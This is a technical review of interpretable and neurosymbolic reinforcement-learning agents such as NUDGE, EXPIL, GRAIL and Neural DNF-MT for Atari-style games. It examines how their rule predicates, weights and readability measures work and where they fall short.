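Reading the rules can reveal mistakes. The researchers gave the rules names such as "right to eat" for clarity, but in Threefish, NUDGE's weakest game, some names don't match the conditions. If the predicates work as they do in Getout, "right to eat" moves the agent right, away from its food, when a smaller fish is on its left. "Up to eat" applies when the fish on the left is bigger than the agent and therefore dangerous. Someone who trusted the names would misunderstand the policy, but they could check the names against the conditions, which a neural network would not provide.

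NUDGE uses gradients to explain its actions. A gradient measures how much the result of an action's rule would change if the value of one fact changed slightly. In the state from the overview figure, the facts that the agent has no key and that the key is to its right have large gradients for going right. Delfosse and colleagues put this into words by saying that the agent goes right because it doesn't have the key and the key is on its right.

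The size of these gradients is a poor guide to importance. When a rule multiplies the values of its conditions, the gradient for one condition is the rule's weight times the values of all the others, so the least certain condition always gets the largest gradient. In the worked example, the gradient is 0.91 for not having the key, 0.85 for the key being on the right and 0.82 for each of the two object types. The rule needs all four conditions equally, so the ranking shows only which one was least certain in NUDGE.

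The researchers also computed gradients for a neural agent in the same state. The largest were for the key's horizontal position (1.22), the key's horizontal speed (1.21) and the enemy's vertical speed (1.10), while the agent's own position was not among the top four. They conclude that the network relies on irrelevant information, which may well be true, but they tested only one state here. NUDGE also has no predicate for speed, so its explanation could not have included speed.

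### What the weights decide

In the worked example, an enemy is close and the key is to the right, so one rule recommends jumping and another recommends going right. The agent prefers to go right because that rule has a weight of 0.98 and the jump rule has a weight of 0.65. The trained Getout policy has the same two rules, but with weights of 0.29 for going right and 0.57 for jumping. With those weights, jumping gets 0.52 and going right gets 0.24, so the agent prefers to jump. Without the weights, the two policies would look the same to a reader.

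Even with the weights, a reader can tell which rule wins but not why. A person might say that losing to the enemy is worse than reaching the key a little later, but NUDGE has no rule that expresses this priority. Its weights reflect only what earned more reward in training. The same is true of a neural network's weights, but NUDGE has far fewer, and each belongs to a rule that people can read.

The gradient explanation also leaves out the conflict. The enemy's distance does not appear in the rule for going right, so the rule's gradient with respect to that distance is zero. But a more distant enemy would lower the score for jumping and make going right more likely. The explanation therefore doesn't show why the agent goes right instead of jumping. The gradient of the final action probability would include the enemy's effect, because the softmax calculates that probability from the scores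 of all the actions.

How well the rules play can depend heavily on their weights. In Loot, they play no better than chance with every weight fixed at 1, but match people with trained weights. Part of the difference may come from poor candidate rules that training would have switched off. Even so, a reader who knew only the rules could not have predicted that the agent plays well. The printed policies also omit some of the weights, because they list only one rule per slot. Where that rule has a weight of 0.29, the other candidates share the remaining 0.71.

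The final rules also describe a different agent from the teacher. The teacher only helps NUDGE select candidate rules, and the training that follows rewards a high return, not agreement with the teacher. Delfosse and colleagues write that NUDGE distils the neural policy into rules, but the rules replace the network rather than serve as a surrogate for it. In Threefish they get a higher return than PPO, so they must act differently in some states.

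The learned rules can still pick up the teacher's faults, as distilled trees do. If a Pong teacher follows the enemy paddle, rules that mention that paddle will score well in the search, and training the weights on ordinary Pong would not remove those rules.

### Learning rules without a teacher

Baugh, Dickens and Russo (2025), in *Neural DNF-MT*, do without both the teacher's guidance and the list of permitted rules. They train a network whose structure already has the form of logic. DNF stands for disjunctive normal form, which means a set of alternatives joined by "or", each consisting of conditions joined by "and". The first layer of the network contains "and" nodes and the second "or" nodes. Each node computes

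tanh(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + β)

where each input x runs from −1 (false) to 1 (true), and the tanh function keeps the output within the same range. The number β determines the type of node. For "and", it is the largest weight minus the sum of all the weights, ignoring minus signs, and for "or" it is the same number with the opposite sign.

An "and" node with two weights of 6 has β = 6 − 12 = −6. If both inputs are true, the total is 6 + 6 − 6 = 6, and the output is almost 1. If only one is true, the total is 6 − 6 − 6 = −6, and the output is almost −1. An "or" node has β = +6, so one true input is enough to make the output true. A negative weight means "not". At the start of training, β is a tenth of its full size, because the network may fail to learn any rules if the logic is strict from the beginning.

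The network learns through PPO with an ordinary neural critic, and extra terms in the training objective push its values towards clear-cut true or false. Afterwards, a program removes connections that make little or no difference to the agent's behaviour. It rounds the remaining weights to −6, 0 or 6, removes any connections that have become unnecessary, and writes out the result as a logic program. If the best policy always takes the same action in the same state, the program has no weights at all. In a short corridor where left and right are swapped in one position, the whole policy is:

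```
action(left) :- in_s_1.
action(right) :- not in_s_1.
```

If the agent can see only the walls and not its position, the best policy involves chance, so the program gives each action a probability. With no wall on either side, the agent goes left with probability 0.581 and right with probability 0.419.

Rounding removes the weights that make NUDGE's policies hard to follow, but the agent sometimes needed the information in them. In an example from Baugh and colleagues, three conditions support the same action with weights of 1.29, 0.76 and 4.33. In one state, only the condition with weight 0.76 holds, and the network correctly rejects the action. After rounding, all three weights are 6, so any one condition is enough. The program then selects this action along with another, so the agent has no single move to make.

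The losses vary by task. In blackjack, the trained network won 42.2 per cent of its games and the extracted program 40.8 per cent, when both chose actions at random according to their probabilities. In Taxi, Baugh and colleagues could not find settings that trained the network directly, so they distilled it from an ordinary network. After rounding, the distilled network failed to finish within 200 steps from about 3 of the 300 starting states, on average. In Door Corridor, the agent opens three doors on its way to a goal. It learned to finish in 26 of 32 training runs. The researchers could turn 25 of these 26 trained agents into programs, all of which took the shortest route.

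These tasks are much smaller than Atari games, and Baugh and colleagues did not test their system on Getout, Threefish or Loot, so its scores are not evidence of whether it would play those games better than NUDGE. Their system does allow more exact editing. For policies without chance, the researchers proved that the rounded network and the logic program always give the same answer, whichever one is converted into the other. A person can therefore change the program and convert it back into a network, which runs much faster than the program.

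The researchers tested rule editing on two modified versions of Door Corridor. In one, the agent has to toggle the goal while standing in front of it, and in the other, while standing on it. An ordinary network trained on the original game failed both without retraining. After they edited a few rules, the logic program completed both in the fewest possible steps, and so did the network converted from it.

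One of the added rules makes the agent toggle if `a_1` and `a_12` are true and `a_3` is false. The network created these predicates from the grid of squares in front of the agent. They are numbered rather than named, so a person has to work out which squares each one depends on before changing such a rule.

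## Where the predicates come from and what they mean

NUDGE's rules look easier to read than rules about `a_12` because their predicates have names such as `closeby` and `on_right`. People chose those names and wrote the code that determines when each predicate holds. A reader who relies on the names therefore also relies on that code, and the agent can use only the distinctions that someone programmed.

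### Predicates written by hand

For Getout, Delfosse and colleagues gave NUDGE predicates for an object's type, whether two objects are close, which side of another object an object is on, and whether the agent has the key. For Loot they added colour and vertical position. For Threefish they added relative size and whether an object is high or low in the water.

Each list is a strong hint about how to play. A beginner who learns that Getout depends on having the key, which side things are on, and whether the enemy is close knows most of the strategy. PPO received the same objects but none of these hints, so NUDGE's better results on the altered games come partly from human knowledge, not only from its use of rules. Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that NUDGE can approximate a neural policy only if its predicates are expressive enough, and leave the automatic discovery of predicates to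 future work.

A predicate's name can also omit a numeric threshold. The rule "jump if an enemy is close" reads the same whether "close" means within 5 units or within 50, but agents using these two thresholds would jump at very different moments. To predict when an agent will jump, a reader needs the threshold, which is only in the code.

### How EXPIL finds useful distinctions

EXPIL, developed by Sha and colleagues, extends NUDGE with predicate invention, in which the program defines new predicates itself. It searches for them in recordings of a trained agent's play. For each game, the researchers randomly sampled 800 state-action pairs per action from these recordings, for a total of 2,400 pairs across the three actions used in Getout. Each state records which objects exist and where they are.

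People still supply two general functions, the distance between two objects and the direction from one to the other. They also supply the predicate `NotExist`, which holds if an object is absent. EXPIL divides the values of each function into ranges. In Getout it used 100 ranges of distance, each covering 1 per cent of the maximum, and 90 ranges of direction, each 4 degrees wide. Each range is a candidate predicate for every pair of objects EXPIL considers. For example, `Dist_[0.04,0.05)(enemy, player)` holds if the distance between the enemy and the player is at least 4 per cent of the maximum but less than 5 per cent.

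Most of these candidates are useless, so EXPIL scores them with two measures:

necessity(e) = (1/|S⁺|) · Σ r_e(s), summed over the states in S⁺

sufficiency(e) = (1/|S⁻|) · Σ (1 − r_e(s)), summed over the states in S⁻

S⁺ contains the recorded states in which the teacher took a particular action, and S⁻ contains those in which it took a different one. The value r_e(s), between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the expression e, which can be a single predicate or a whole rule, holds in state s. Necessity is high if e usually holds when the teacher takes the action, and sufficiency is high if e rarely holds when it takes a different action.

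Suppose, with invented numbers, that the recordings contain 20 states in which the teacher jumps and 40 in which it does not:

| Distance to the enemy | Jump states | Other states | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 to 0.05 | 4 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 to 0.06 | 6 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.975 |
| 0.06 to 0.07 | 4 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.975 |
| 0.07 to 0.08 | 3 | 2 | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| 0.08 to 0.09 | 3 | 16 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
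| All five ranges joined | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| The first four joined | 17 | 4 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

Each narrow range has low necessity because the teacher jumps at several different distances. In the real Getout data, fewer than 2 per cent of the candidates had a necessity above 0.1, the threshold for EXPIL to keep them.

Like NUDGE, the program then builds rules by beam search, adding one condition at a time and keeping only the best few rules in each round. EXPIL starts with a rule that has no conditions, such as "always jump", and ranks the candidates by necessity.

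Next, EXPIL groups rules that concern the same objects and relation but different ranges, and joins them with "or" into one predicate. This merged predicate usually has high necessity and low sufficiency, like the one with five ranges in the example. EXPIL therefore removes ranges one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal raises sufficiency most, until sufficiency reaches a set threshold. In the example, it first removes the range from 0.08 to 0.09. EXPIL can then use the merged predicate to build further rules. Finally, it trains the rules' weights through play, using NUDGE's method.

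For Getout, EXPIL invented a predicate called `InvP1`, which holds if the enemy's distance is between 0.04 and 0.08. Two of the rules that use it, in slightly shortened notation, are:

```
jump :- InvP1, Dir_[4,8)(enemy, player).
jump :- InvP1, NotExist(key), Dir_[184,188)(door, player).
```

Sha and colleagues interpret `InvP1` as a safe distance for jumping. It resembles NUDGE's `closeby`, except that `InvP1` is false when the enemy is closer than 0.04, which is when a person would be most likely to call it close. A well-trained teacher has probably jumped before the enemy gets that near, so the recordings would contain few examples of enemies at that distance.

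### What necessity and sufficiency leave out

The two measures, necessity and sufficiency, are weaker than their names suggest. Necessity measures how often a fact holds when the teacher takes a given action. Sufficiency measures how often the fact is absent when the teacher does something else, so a predicate that never holds in any state has a perfect sufficiency of 1. Sha and colleagues present both as measuring how probable it is that a fact leads to an action, but neither does, and necessity measures the reverse.

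The equal number of recordings per action also matters. Suppose the teacher jumps in 5 per cent of its decisions, and a predicate has a necessity of 0.85 and a sufficiency of 0.90. In 1,000 decisions, the predicate would hold in about 42 of the 50 jump states and in 95 of the 950 others. The teacher would then jump in only 31 per cent of the states where the predicate holds, despite its high sufficiency.

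Both measures count what occurs together, so they cannot separate the teacher's reasons from conditions that usually accompany them. The direction of the door may be such a condition in the second Getout rule. An agent that needs to jump over an enemy has little reason to check where the door is, but a teacher that has already collected the key will usually be heading for the door when it jumps. The search adds a condition in every round and ranks the results by necessity, which favours conditions that are common when the teacher jumps, whether or not the jump depends on them.

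### How much of the skill depends on the predicates

Sha and colleagues compared EXPIL with PPO and with a version of NUDGE that had no game-specific predicates:

| Game | Random play | NUDGE without its predicates | EXPIL | PPO | People | EXPIL's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getout | −22.5 | −26.1 | 13.7 | 3.8 | 13.5 | 27 |
| Loot | 0.6 | −0.2 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 101 |
| Threefish | −0.7 | −0.5 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 2.5 | 59 |

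EXPIL matched human players in Getout and beat PPO in both Getout and Threefish. It scored slightly lower than PPO in Loot, so the paper's general claim that EXPIL outperforms neural agents holds in two of the three games.

With hand-made predicates, NUDGE had scored 17.9 in Getout, 5.7 in Loot and 0.05 in Threefish. Without them, it did worse than random play in Getout and Loot. NUDGE can't invent predicates, and these results show that its rules can do almost nothing without suitable ones. If a rule can refer only to the types of objects, it applies in nearly every state, so the agent chooses between its actions in much the same way wherever it is. An agent that always favours one action can easily do worse than one that moves at random.

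NUDGE's rules play Loot no better than chance without their trained weights, even when the predicates are hand-made. The agent evidently needs good predicates, rules that combine them and suitable weights, and removing the predicates or the weights can destroy its skill.

EXPIL's scores suggest that fairly general knowledge can replace much of the knowledge people had built into NUDGE. In Getout, NUDGE with hand-made predicates beat random play by 40.4 points, and EXPIL beat it by 36.2. In Loot, the margins were 5.1 for NUDGE and 3.7 for EXPIL, while in Threefish EXPIL did slightly better than NUDGE. The comparison is approximate because the scores come from different papers, though the averages for random play agree.

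EXPIL still gets more help than its paper's phrase "zero background knowledge" suggests. The object list already distinguishes the enemy from the key and the door. `NotExist(key)` probably serves the same purpose as NUDGE's "has the key", since the key disappears from the level when the agent picks it up. The number of direction ranges also differs by game, with 90 in Getout, 8 in Loot and 10 in Threefish, and the published settings give distance ranges only for Getout. If the Threefish rules use no distances, they cannot distinguish a nearby big fish from a distant one, which may help explain why EXPIL still performs well below people in that game.

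### Can anyone read 101 rules?

Sha and colleagues call EXPIL's rules fully explainable. Each condition has an exact definition that someone could check with a ruler and a protractor, so a single rule is easy to apply by hand, but understanding the policy is harder.

The direction ranges show why. Getout takes place along a floor, so directions near 0 and 180 degrees presumably mean that an object is to one side or the other. A reader who knows which side is which can translate `Dir_[184,188)` into "left" or "right". But the range leaves out directions between 180 and 184 degrees. At a horizontal distance of 50 units, a direction 4 to 8 degrees off the horizontal means a height difference of about 3.5 to 7 units. The rule may therefore depend on a small height difference that no player would mention, and it doesn't explain why that difference should matter.

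The number of rules is a bigger obstacle. In Loot, EXPIL has 101 rules, an average of about 25 for each of the four actions, while the smallest version of NUDGE has 8. To predict a move, a reader has to find every rule that applies, combine their weighted results and compare the totals for all four actions. A reader can still use the rules to check narrow points, such as whether any jump rule mentions the door. But the rules are unlikely to give a reader a general idea of how the agent plays, and Sha and colleagues did not test whether they do.

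Sha and colleagues' main reservation about EXPIL is that, as in NUDGE, weights settle conflicts between rules, with no rule to explain why one consideration should outweigh another. They think a more explainable agent should give a logical reason for such choices, which would require more background knowledge and causal reasoning. They also note that EXPIL works only with distance and direction, and suggest adding other physical concepts such as time and weight.

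### "Left of" in three games

EXPIL creates exact tests but gives them names that mean nothing to a reader. GRAIL instead starts with familiar words and learns the tests behind them. *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the need for this with the phrase "left of", whose meaning depends on the game. In Kangaroo, being left of a ladder is useful only if the player is also on the same platform. In Seaquest, the submarine can be left of a diver at any depth. In Skiing, where the player steers downhill between pairs of flags, the relevant point is the middle of the next gate.

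People adjust the meaning without thinking, but programmers have to write a new grounding for each game. This can be difficult even when the concept is clear. *Learning Relational Concepts in Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning* (Rößler, 2025), a master's thesis on an earlier version of GRAIL, points out that the player character in Kangaroo has to overlap a ladder to climb it. Without the game's code, a programmer has to find the exact region by trial and error.

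GRAIL builds on BlendRL, the hybrid in which rules and a network share control. It replaces the hand-written code for each spatial predicate with a small neural network. Each network takes the horizontal and vertical offsets between the player and another object, divided by the screen's width and height, and outputs a degree of truth between 0 and 1. People or language models still supply the list of predicates and the rules that use them.

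### Why reward does not settle the meaning

Rößler trained these small networks in Kangaroo by adjusting them to increase the agent's reward. The predicate `on_ladder` came to mean something like "two floors below a ladder" in one run and "one floor below a ladder on the opposite side" in another, though the agents still reached the child from some starting points.

The rule "climb if on a ladder" applies if the player is on any of the three ladders, so the program checks the player's offset from each of them. In Rößler's example, the player stands on one ladder, at offset (0, 0), and its offsets from the other two are (100, 50) and (0, 100). If climbing turns out well, training can make the rule apply by raising the value of `on_ladder` at any of the three offsets, and each change improves the agent's behaviour in this state equally. The smooth "or" that combines the ladders then passes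 most of the adjustment to whichever value is already largest, so an early mistake tends to grow.

Other states can narrow down what a predicate means. If the agent learns that climbing is useless in one state with an offset of (0, 100) and in another with an offset of (100, 50), only (0, 0) is left as the meaning of "on a ladder". But Kangaroo's ladders never move and the player mostly stands on floors, so the agent may never see enough of these states. Seaquest's divers, however, appear in changing arrangements, and sometimes only one is on screen. Rößler found that reward alone gave mostly sensible predicates in that game.

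This is the same ambiguity as in Pong, where the ball and the enemy paddle move together. In Kangaroo, the player's positions relative to different ladders always occur together. The problem also affects agents that learn a symbolic model of their environment and use it to predict rewards. *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models* (2026) notes that, without labels for the symbols, such a model can learn any mapping that is good enough to solve the training task.

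A freely learned predicate can also make a rule empty. In Rößler's program for Kangaroo, the rule for going right has a single condition, `left_of_ladder`. If this predicate is trained only to increase reward, it will come to hold wherever going right increases reward. The rule then means only "go right where going right increases reward", and a small network of about 2,300 weights makes the decision.

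### Using a language model as a guide

Shindo and colleagues therefore add a source of ordinary meaning. They describe the game to a language model, either Claude 4 Sonnet or GPT-4o, and ask it for a short Python function for each predicate. This function g gives a general version of what "left of a ladder" means. During training, GRAIL compares it with the learned predicate v at 2,401 offsets, arranged in a grid of 49 by 49. The alignment loss is the average, over all predicates and grid points, of

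−[g · log v + (1 − g) · log(1 − v)]

If the guide's value at some point is 1 and the learned value is 0.9, the loss there is 0.11. If the learned value is only 0.1, the loss is 2.30. The complete training objective, which the program tries to make as small as possible, is

L = L_play + c · (1 − d · t/T) · L_align

L_play is BlendRL's objective, based on PPO, and L_align is the alignment loss. The number c determines how strongly the guide influences the predicates. The fraction t/T is the share of training completed, and d determines how much the guide's influence fades over training. With c = 0.3 and d = 1, the alignment loss has a weight of 0.3 at the start, 0.15 halfway through and 0 at the end. With the same c and d = 0, the weight stays at 0.3.

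Shindo and colleagues train the agent in two stages, because it must learn what the predicates mean before it can learn which rules are useful. In the first stage, the agent uses only the rules to play a version of the game without enemies. It earns reward only for major achievements, such as reaching the child in Kangaroo or rescuing six divers in Seaquest. In the second stage, they restore the enemies, keep the rules for choosing actions fixed, and train a neural policy to share control with the rules.

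The average returns after the first stage were:

| Source of the predicates' meaning | Kangaroo | Seaquest | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code written by experts | 3,683 | 983 | – |
| Claude's definitions, unchanged | 910 | 559 | −5,388 |
| GPT-4o's definitions, unchanged | 1,112 | 783 | −5,171 |
| Reward alone | 1,280 | 953 | −5,086 |
| GRAIL guided by Claude | 3,625 | 981 | −5,021 |
| GRAIL guided by GPT-4o | 3,540 | 874 | −5,253 |
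| No predicates (PPO) | 1,045 | 453 | −5,492 |

In Kangaroo, the language model's definitions and reward together nearly matched the experts' code, though neither was enough alone. GPT-4o's definition of "left of a ladder" covered the whole width of a floor but too little of its height, while Claude's covered the height but stopped too close to the ladder. Training corrected both. In Seaquest and Skiing, reward alone did about as well as GRAIL and better than the version guided by GPT-4o. The language model's guidance therefore clearly helped in only one of the three games, Kangaroo, where the layout leaves the predicates' meaning most ambiguous. Each average comes from only three training runs, and the reported results are for the best of several values of c.

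Some of the learned meanings are sensible adaptations. In Skiing, the version guided by Claude learned to treat the player as "left of a flag" when the player was both left of the flag and still uphill from it. A skier has to steer before reaching a gate, so this test is more useful for steering than horizontal position alone.

### When reward pulls against ordinary meaning

In Kangaroo, the agent achieved more goals as its predicates moved further from the language model's definitions, partly because those definitions were inaccurate. But the alignment loss cannot distinguish a correction from a distortion. Rößler's agents attached predicates to the wrong ladders when the pull was constant at 0.1 or less, and copied the guide's errors when it was constant at 1.0. A value of 0.3 worked best, and letting the pull fade made the exact value matter less. If the pull fades to zero, though, the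 guide gives a predicate only a good starting point, and nothing at the end of training keeps its meaning matched to its name.

In Seaquest, the agent guided by Claude had lower values for `left_of_diver` than for `right_of_diver`, even at equal distances. When it was between two divers, it therefore tended to go to the one on its left, which kept it from hesitating. In Rößler's tests, this agent rescued divers about 15 per cent more often than the one with hand-written predicates. He doubts whether the preference was a learned strategy, because Claude's own definition of `left_of_diver` also had low values. Whatever the cause of the low values, `left_of_diver` now reflects both the diver's position and a preference for going left, which a reader would expect to find in the rule weights.

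The tension was greater in the full games, where the agent also earned points for defeating enemies:

| Agent | Kangaroo: return | Kangaroo: child reached, per episode | Seaquest: return | Seaquest: all divers rescued, per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,589 | 0.65 | 2,216 | 0 |
| Hand-written predicates | 5,925 | 3.48 | 4,706 | 0 |
| GRAIL guided by GPT-4o | 4,993 | 0.66 | 334 | 1.05 |
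| GRAIL guided by Claude | 8,155 | 0.79 | 868 | 0.87 |

GRAIL guided by Claude earned the highest return in Kangaroo, but it reached the child less than a quarter as often as the agent with hand-written predicates. Its return also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 4,615 across three runs. In Seaquest, only the GRAIL agents rescued all the divers, but their returns were far lower than PPO's.

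Shindo and colleagues credit the learned concepts for the rescues. Rößler's thesis contains the same results but explains them differently. He found that the neural policy made most decisions in both games, because training had reduced the weights of the rules that hand control to the logic policy, some to 0.01 or 0.02. He concludes that the logic policy contributed little. If he is right, the rescues are not good evidence for the learned meanings, and someone reading the rules for choosing actions would learn little about how either agent played.

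### Familiar words for unfamiliar tests

The predicates that decide when the network takes over also changed in meaning. In Kangaroo, `close_by_monkey` came to hold for a monkey on the floor above, although monkeys can attack only on the player's own floor. The agent had learned to wait at the right-hand edge and punch each monkey as it climbed down, and the new meaning kept the network in control while the agent waited. The network played most of the game, although someone who read "the network takes over when a monkey is close" would expect it to handle only brief emergencies.

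Researchers can disagree about whether such a change is a mistake, and the predicate's name does not settle the question. In Seaquest, `close_by_enemy` came to hold across much of the screen. Shindo and colleagues consider this a good adaptation, since enemies enter from both sides and move horizontally. Rößler calls almost the same result a failure to separate the two policies, because the predicate holds even when an enemy is far away.

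An anonymous reviewer for the journal Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence objects to the claim that GRAIL grounds its concepts by itself, because the list of predicates, their roles in the rules and the guiding definitions all come from outside. In the reviewer's view, training only adjusts where on the screen a predicate holds, while the language model supplies its meaning, such as "left of". The reviewer contrasts this with the symbol grounding problem that Stevan Harnad described in 1990, the question of how symbols can get their meaning from something other than more symbols. The reviewer also proposes a useful experiment, giving some predicates the wrong guiding definitions and measuring how much performance and readability suffer.

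Language models can also supply words after training. *End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Textual Explanations* (2024) describes INSIGHT, which learns a policy as formulas over object coordinates. GPT-4 then uses a description of what the quantities in the formulas stand for to explain the policy in ordinary language. Readers can compare this explanation with the formulas, but in GRAIL the word is part of the rule itself, so they may not realise that there is anything to compare it with.

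This makes a familiar name riskier than a meaningless one. Readers have to look up the definition of `InvP1`, but they may assume they already know what `on_ladder` means. Suppose an agent's `on_ladder` really means "two floors below a ladder". In the normal game, the player could be on a ladder every time an observer checks the explanation "it climbed because it was on a ladder", and the explanation would still give the wrong reason. If the upper ladder were moved, the agent would stop climbing the lower one, which would expose the error.

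Readers of GRAIL's rules can also check a predicate by plotting its values at every offset. The predicate's network has only two inputs, so a single heat map shows everything it does, even though its weights are unreadable. Rößler and his colleagues used such maps to find the misplaced ladders and the distant monkeys. This is harder for predicates that depend on size, speed or a third object. A spatial relation among three objects has four inputs, so no single flat picture can show it completely, and an equally fine grid would need about 5.8 million points instead of 2,401.

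## The trade-off between playing strength and readability

Plotting every predicate to check its meaning is practical only if a policy is small. Many researchers expect a policy small enough to read to play worse than a neural network. Some distilled trees do, such as the HalfCheetah tree that kept 56 per cent of its teacher's return, but the LunarLander tree beat its teacher. Playing strength is easy to measure in games, but testing for a trade-off also requires a measure of readability, which most papers lack. In *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023) observe that researchers usually present a few programs and claim they are interpretable. A neural network can also be written as a program, so writing a policy as a program does not guarantee that it is interpretable.

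### Measuring readability without readers

Zachary Lipton distinguished two senses of simulatability in 2018, which Kohler and colleagues adopt in their 2025 comparison of distilled policies. One is how hard it is for a person to work out a single action from a given state. The other is how hard it is to read through the whole policy. The two can rank policies in opposite orders. Take a version of Pong with 20 numbers as input and six actions, and ignore constants:

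| Policy | Work for one decision | Whole policy |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced tree with 1,024 leaves | 10 comparisons | 1,023 tests |
| Linear formula for each action | 120 multiplications | 120 weights |
| Network with two layers of 16 units | 672 multiplications | 672 weights |

The tree is by far the easiest to use for one decision, but it takes the longest to read in full. For this reason, Lipton argued that a compact network can be more readable than a deep tree.

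Most papers on trees count nodes, which measures only the length of the whole policy. A balanced tree with 1,023 tests uses ten of them for each decision, but a tree of the same size that grows down one side can use all 1,023.

Kohler and colleagues instead measure how many seconds a computer takes to choose one action and how many bytes the policy takes up. These measurements mean little if each policy runs on its own optimised software, which can process hundreds of weights at once about as fast as ten. The researchers therefore rewrite every policy as plain Python that performs one operation at a time. A linear policy for the car on the hill, for example, becomes three weighted sums, one per action, followed by comparisons that find the largest. Before this rewriting, policies of the same type got almost the same readability scores whatever their size. Afterwards, larger policies scored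 worse, and trees scored better than networks on run time, which agrees with earlier studies with people. On size in bytes, networks could score better than trees with similar numbers of parameters.

Both measures count computational work, so they don't reflect whether a rule makes sense to a person. For example, INTERPRETER's Seaquest program subtracts a submarine's earlier horizontal position from a shark's height, which a computer does as quickly as it compares a ball with a paddle. The measures also penalise rules that apply to any number of objects. A person can read "jump if any enemy is close" as one short rule, but plain sequential code needs five tests for five enemies. Kohler and colleagues acknowledge that the size of such a policy would change during an episode.

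### What 40,000 small policies show

About 35,000 of the distilled policies in this comparison perform simple control tasks, 5,000 control simulated robots, and only 400 play Atari games, with four games represented. Although the comparison is large, it therefore provides relatively little evidence about video games.

For each task, Kohler and colleagues took the highest-scoring policy of each type and ran it for another 100 episodes. The type with the best combination of score and readability varied by task. It was a small network in LunarLander and a tree in Pong. Simplifying a policy did not always lower its score. In LunarLander, scores fell only when the policies became very simple, and in Pong, only the more readable policies solved the game. Simpler policies may overfit less.

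The teacher in the Pong experiment was a large neural network and played well, so the result does not mean that the game requires a readable policy. The small networks trained to imitate the teacher failed, so the result may reflect how easily each type of copy learns as much as how well it can play.

In Seaquest, where the object list has 180 numbers, no copy of any type reached the 2,000 points that Kohler and colleagues required. They also trained a model to predict how readable a good policy for a task would be. The number of values in the state was the most useful predictor, accounting for 81 per cent of the total importance in predicting run time and 36 per cent in predicting size. The amount of playing strength lost by making a policy readable seems to depend heavily on how much the player has to keep track of.

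### Cutting trees down

Ringer and Tokic approach the trade-off from the other end. They start with trees of up to 1,024 leaves and cut them back step by step, measuring the return as they go. They compare three methods:

- The first limits the tree's depth.
- The second replaces a branch with a single action if nearly all of the training states there call for that action. It measures disagreement as 1 − Σp², where p is the share of states that call for each action. A 90–10 split gives 1 − (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.18.
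- The third removes the least-visited nodes and tests the return after each cut. Suppose the original tree earns 200 points, and the settings allow a loss of 5 per cent per step and 30 per cent overall. If the current tree earns 170, the next one has to earn at least 160, and no tree may fall below 140.

On most tasks, the return declined as the trees shrank, slowly at first and then sharply. The third method did best on most of them. A tree for CartPole kept its performance with only six leaves, and in Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part pendulum, pruning temporarily raised the return. The results for a version of LunarLander with continuous controls were less orderly:

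| Leaves | Average return | Share of the network's return |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 237 | 90% |
| 126 | 164 | 62% |
| 116 | 138 | 52% |
| 32 | 206 | 78% |
| 29 | 185 | 70% |

Reducing the original tree from 1,024 leaves to 32 lowers its return by 13 per cent. The recovery between 116 and 32 leaves may be partly due to chance, since the standard deviations range from about 90 to 165 points. The study covers control tasks rather than Atari games, and its measure of readability is the number of leaves. Ringer and Tokic note that people might find a larger tree easier to read if its tests use clearer concepts.

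### Language models as readers

A language model can stand in for a human reader at little cost. In Bashir and colleagues' method, one copy of GPT-4 explains a program in ordinary language, and a second copy tries to rebuild the program from the explanation alone. A third checks the explanation for programming jargon, because the first could otherwise recite the code line by line. The second copy makes five attempts, and the program's score is how closely the best attempt matches the original's behaviour. The average over a set of programs is called the LINT (LLM-based interpretability) score.

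They tested it on 20 computer-generated programs for MicroRTS, a strategy game in which two players gather resources, build bases and train armies. To make some versions harder to read, they added lines that have no effect on play. One measure of similarity is how often two programs choose the same action, and another is how often they get the same result against ten opponents:

| Compared with the original program | Same action | Same result |
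|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt from an explanation | 94.0% | 84.0% |
| Rebuilt after adding 10 useless lines | 86.6% | 70.5% |
| Rebuilt after adding 23 useless lines | 73.2% | 49.0% |
| A different program from the same set | 73.3% | 61.5% |

The readability score falls as the programs get more cluttered, as it should. With 23 useless lines, the rebuilt program was no closer to the original than another program picked at random. A patient person might do better by noticing that the extra lines do nothing. Bashir and colleagues did not test people, however, and they still regard user studies as the gold standard.

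A language model may recite what it knows about a game instead of explaining the program in front of it. This is a reasonable objection to another of their experiments, in which GPT-4 rebuilt all ten ordinary programs, for tasks such as computing factorials, but none of ten deliberately unreadable versions. A model that recognises a factorial program can explain it with the single word "factorial". MicroRTS is a better test because general knowledge of the game was evidently not enough to reproduce these programs. When GPT-4 received a description of the map but no explanation, its best attempt matched the original's results in only 42 per cent of matches.

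This baseline does not show that the explanations are true. In the example Bashir and colleagues print, the explanation repeats numbers from the program, such as two workers, eight heavy units and 100 light ones. These numbers help the second model rebuild the program whether or not anyone has understood the strategy. The explanation also states purposes that are not in the code, such as setting up a forward base near the enemy. A mistaken purpose would barely affect the score, because the score depends only on how the rebuilt program behaves.

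The objection is harder to dismiss when a language model explains a policy to people. INSIGHT, the system from *End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Textual Explanations*, is a good example because its policies play well. During training, a neural network plays while a set of equations learns to choose the same actions from object coordinates. A penalty pushes unneeded weights in the equations towards zero. On nine Atari games, the equations roughly matched or beat a separately trained neural agent, scoring 20.9 against 20.4 in Pong and 2,666 against 1,805 in Seaquest.

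The equations are technically readable but hard to understand. For example, one of the four intermediate quantities in the Pong policy is the square of a weighted sum of 22 coordinates. When given such equations, GPT-4 at first replied with little more than that the policy was complex. It gave useful explanations only after the researchers described the game and its goal, named the variables and prescribed the steps of the analysis.

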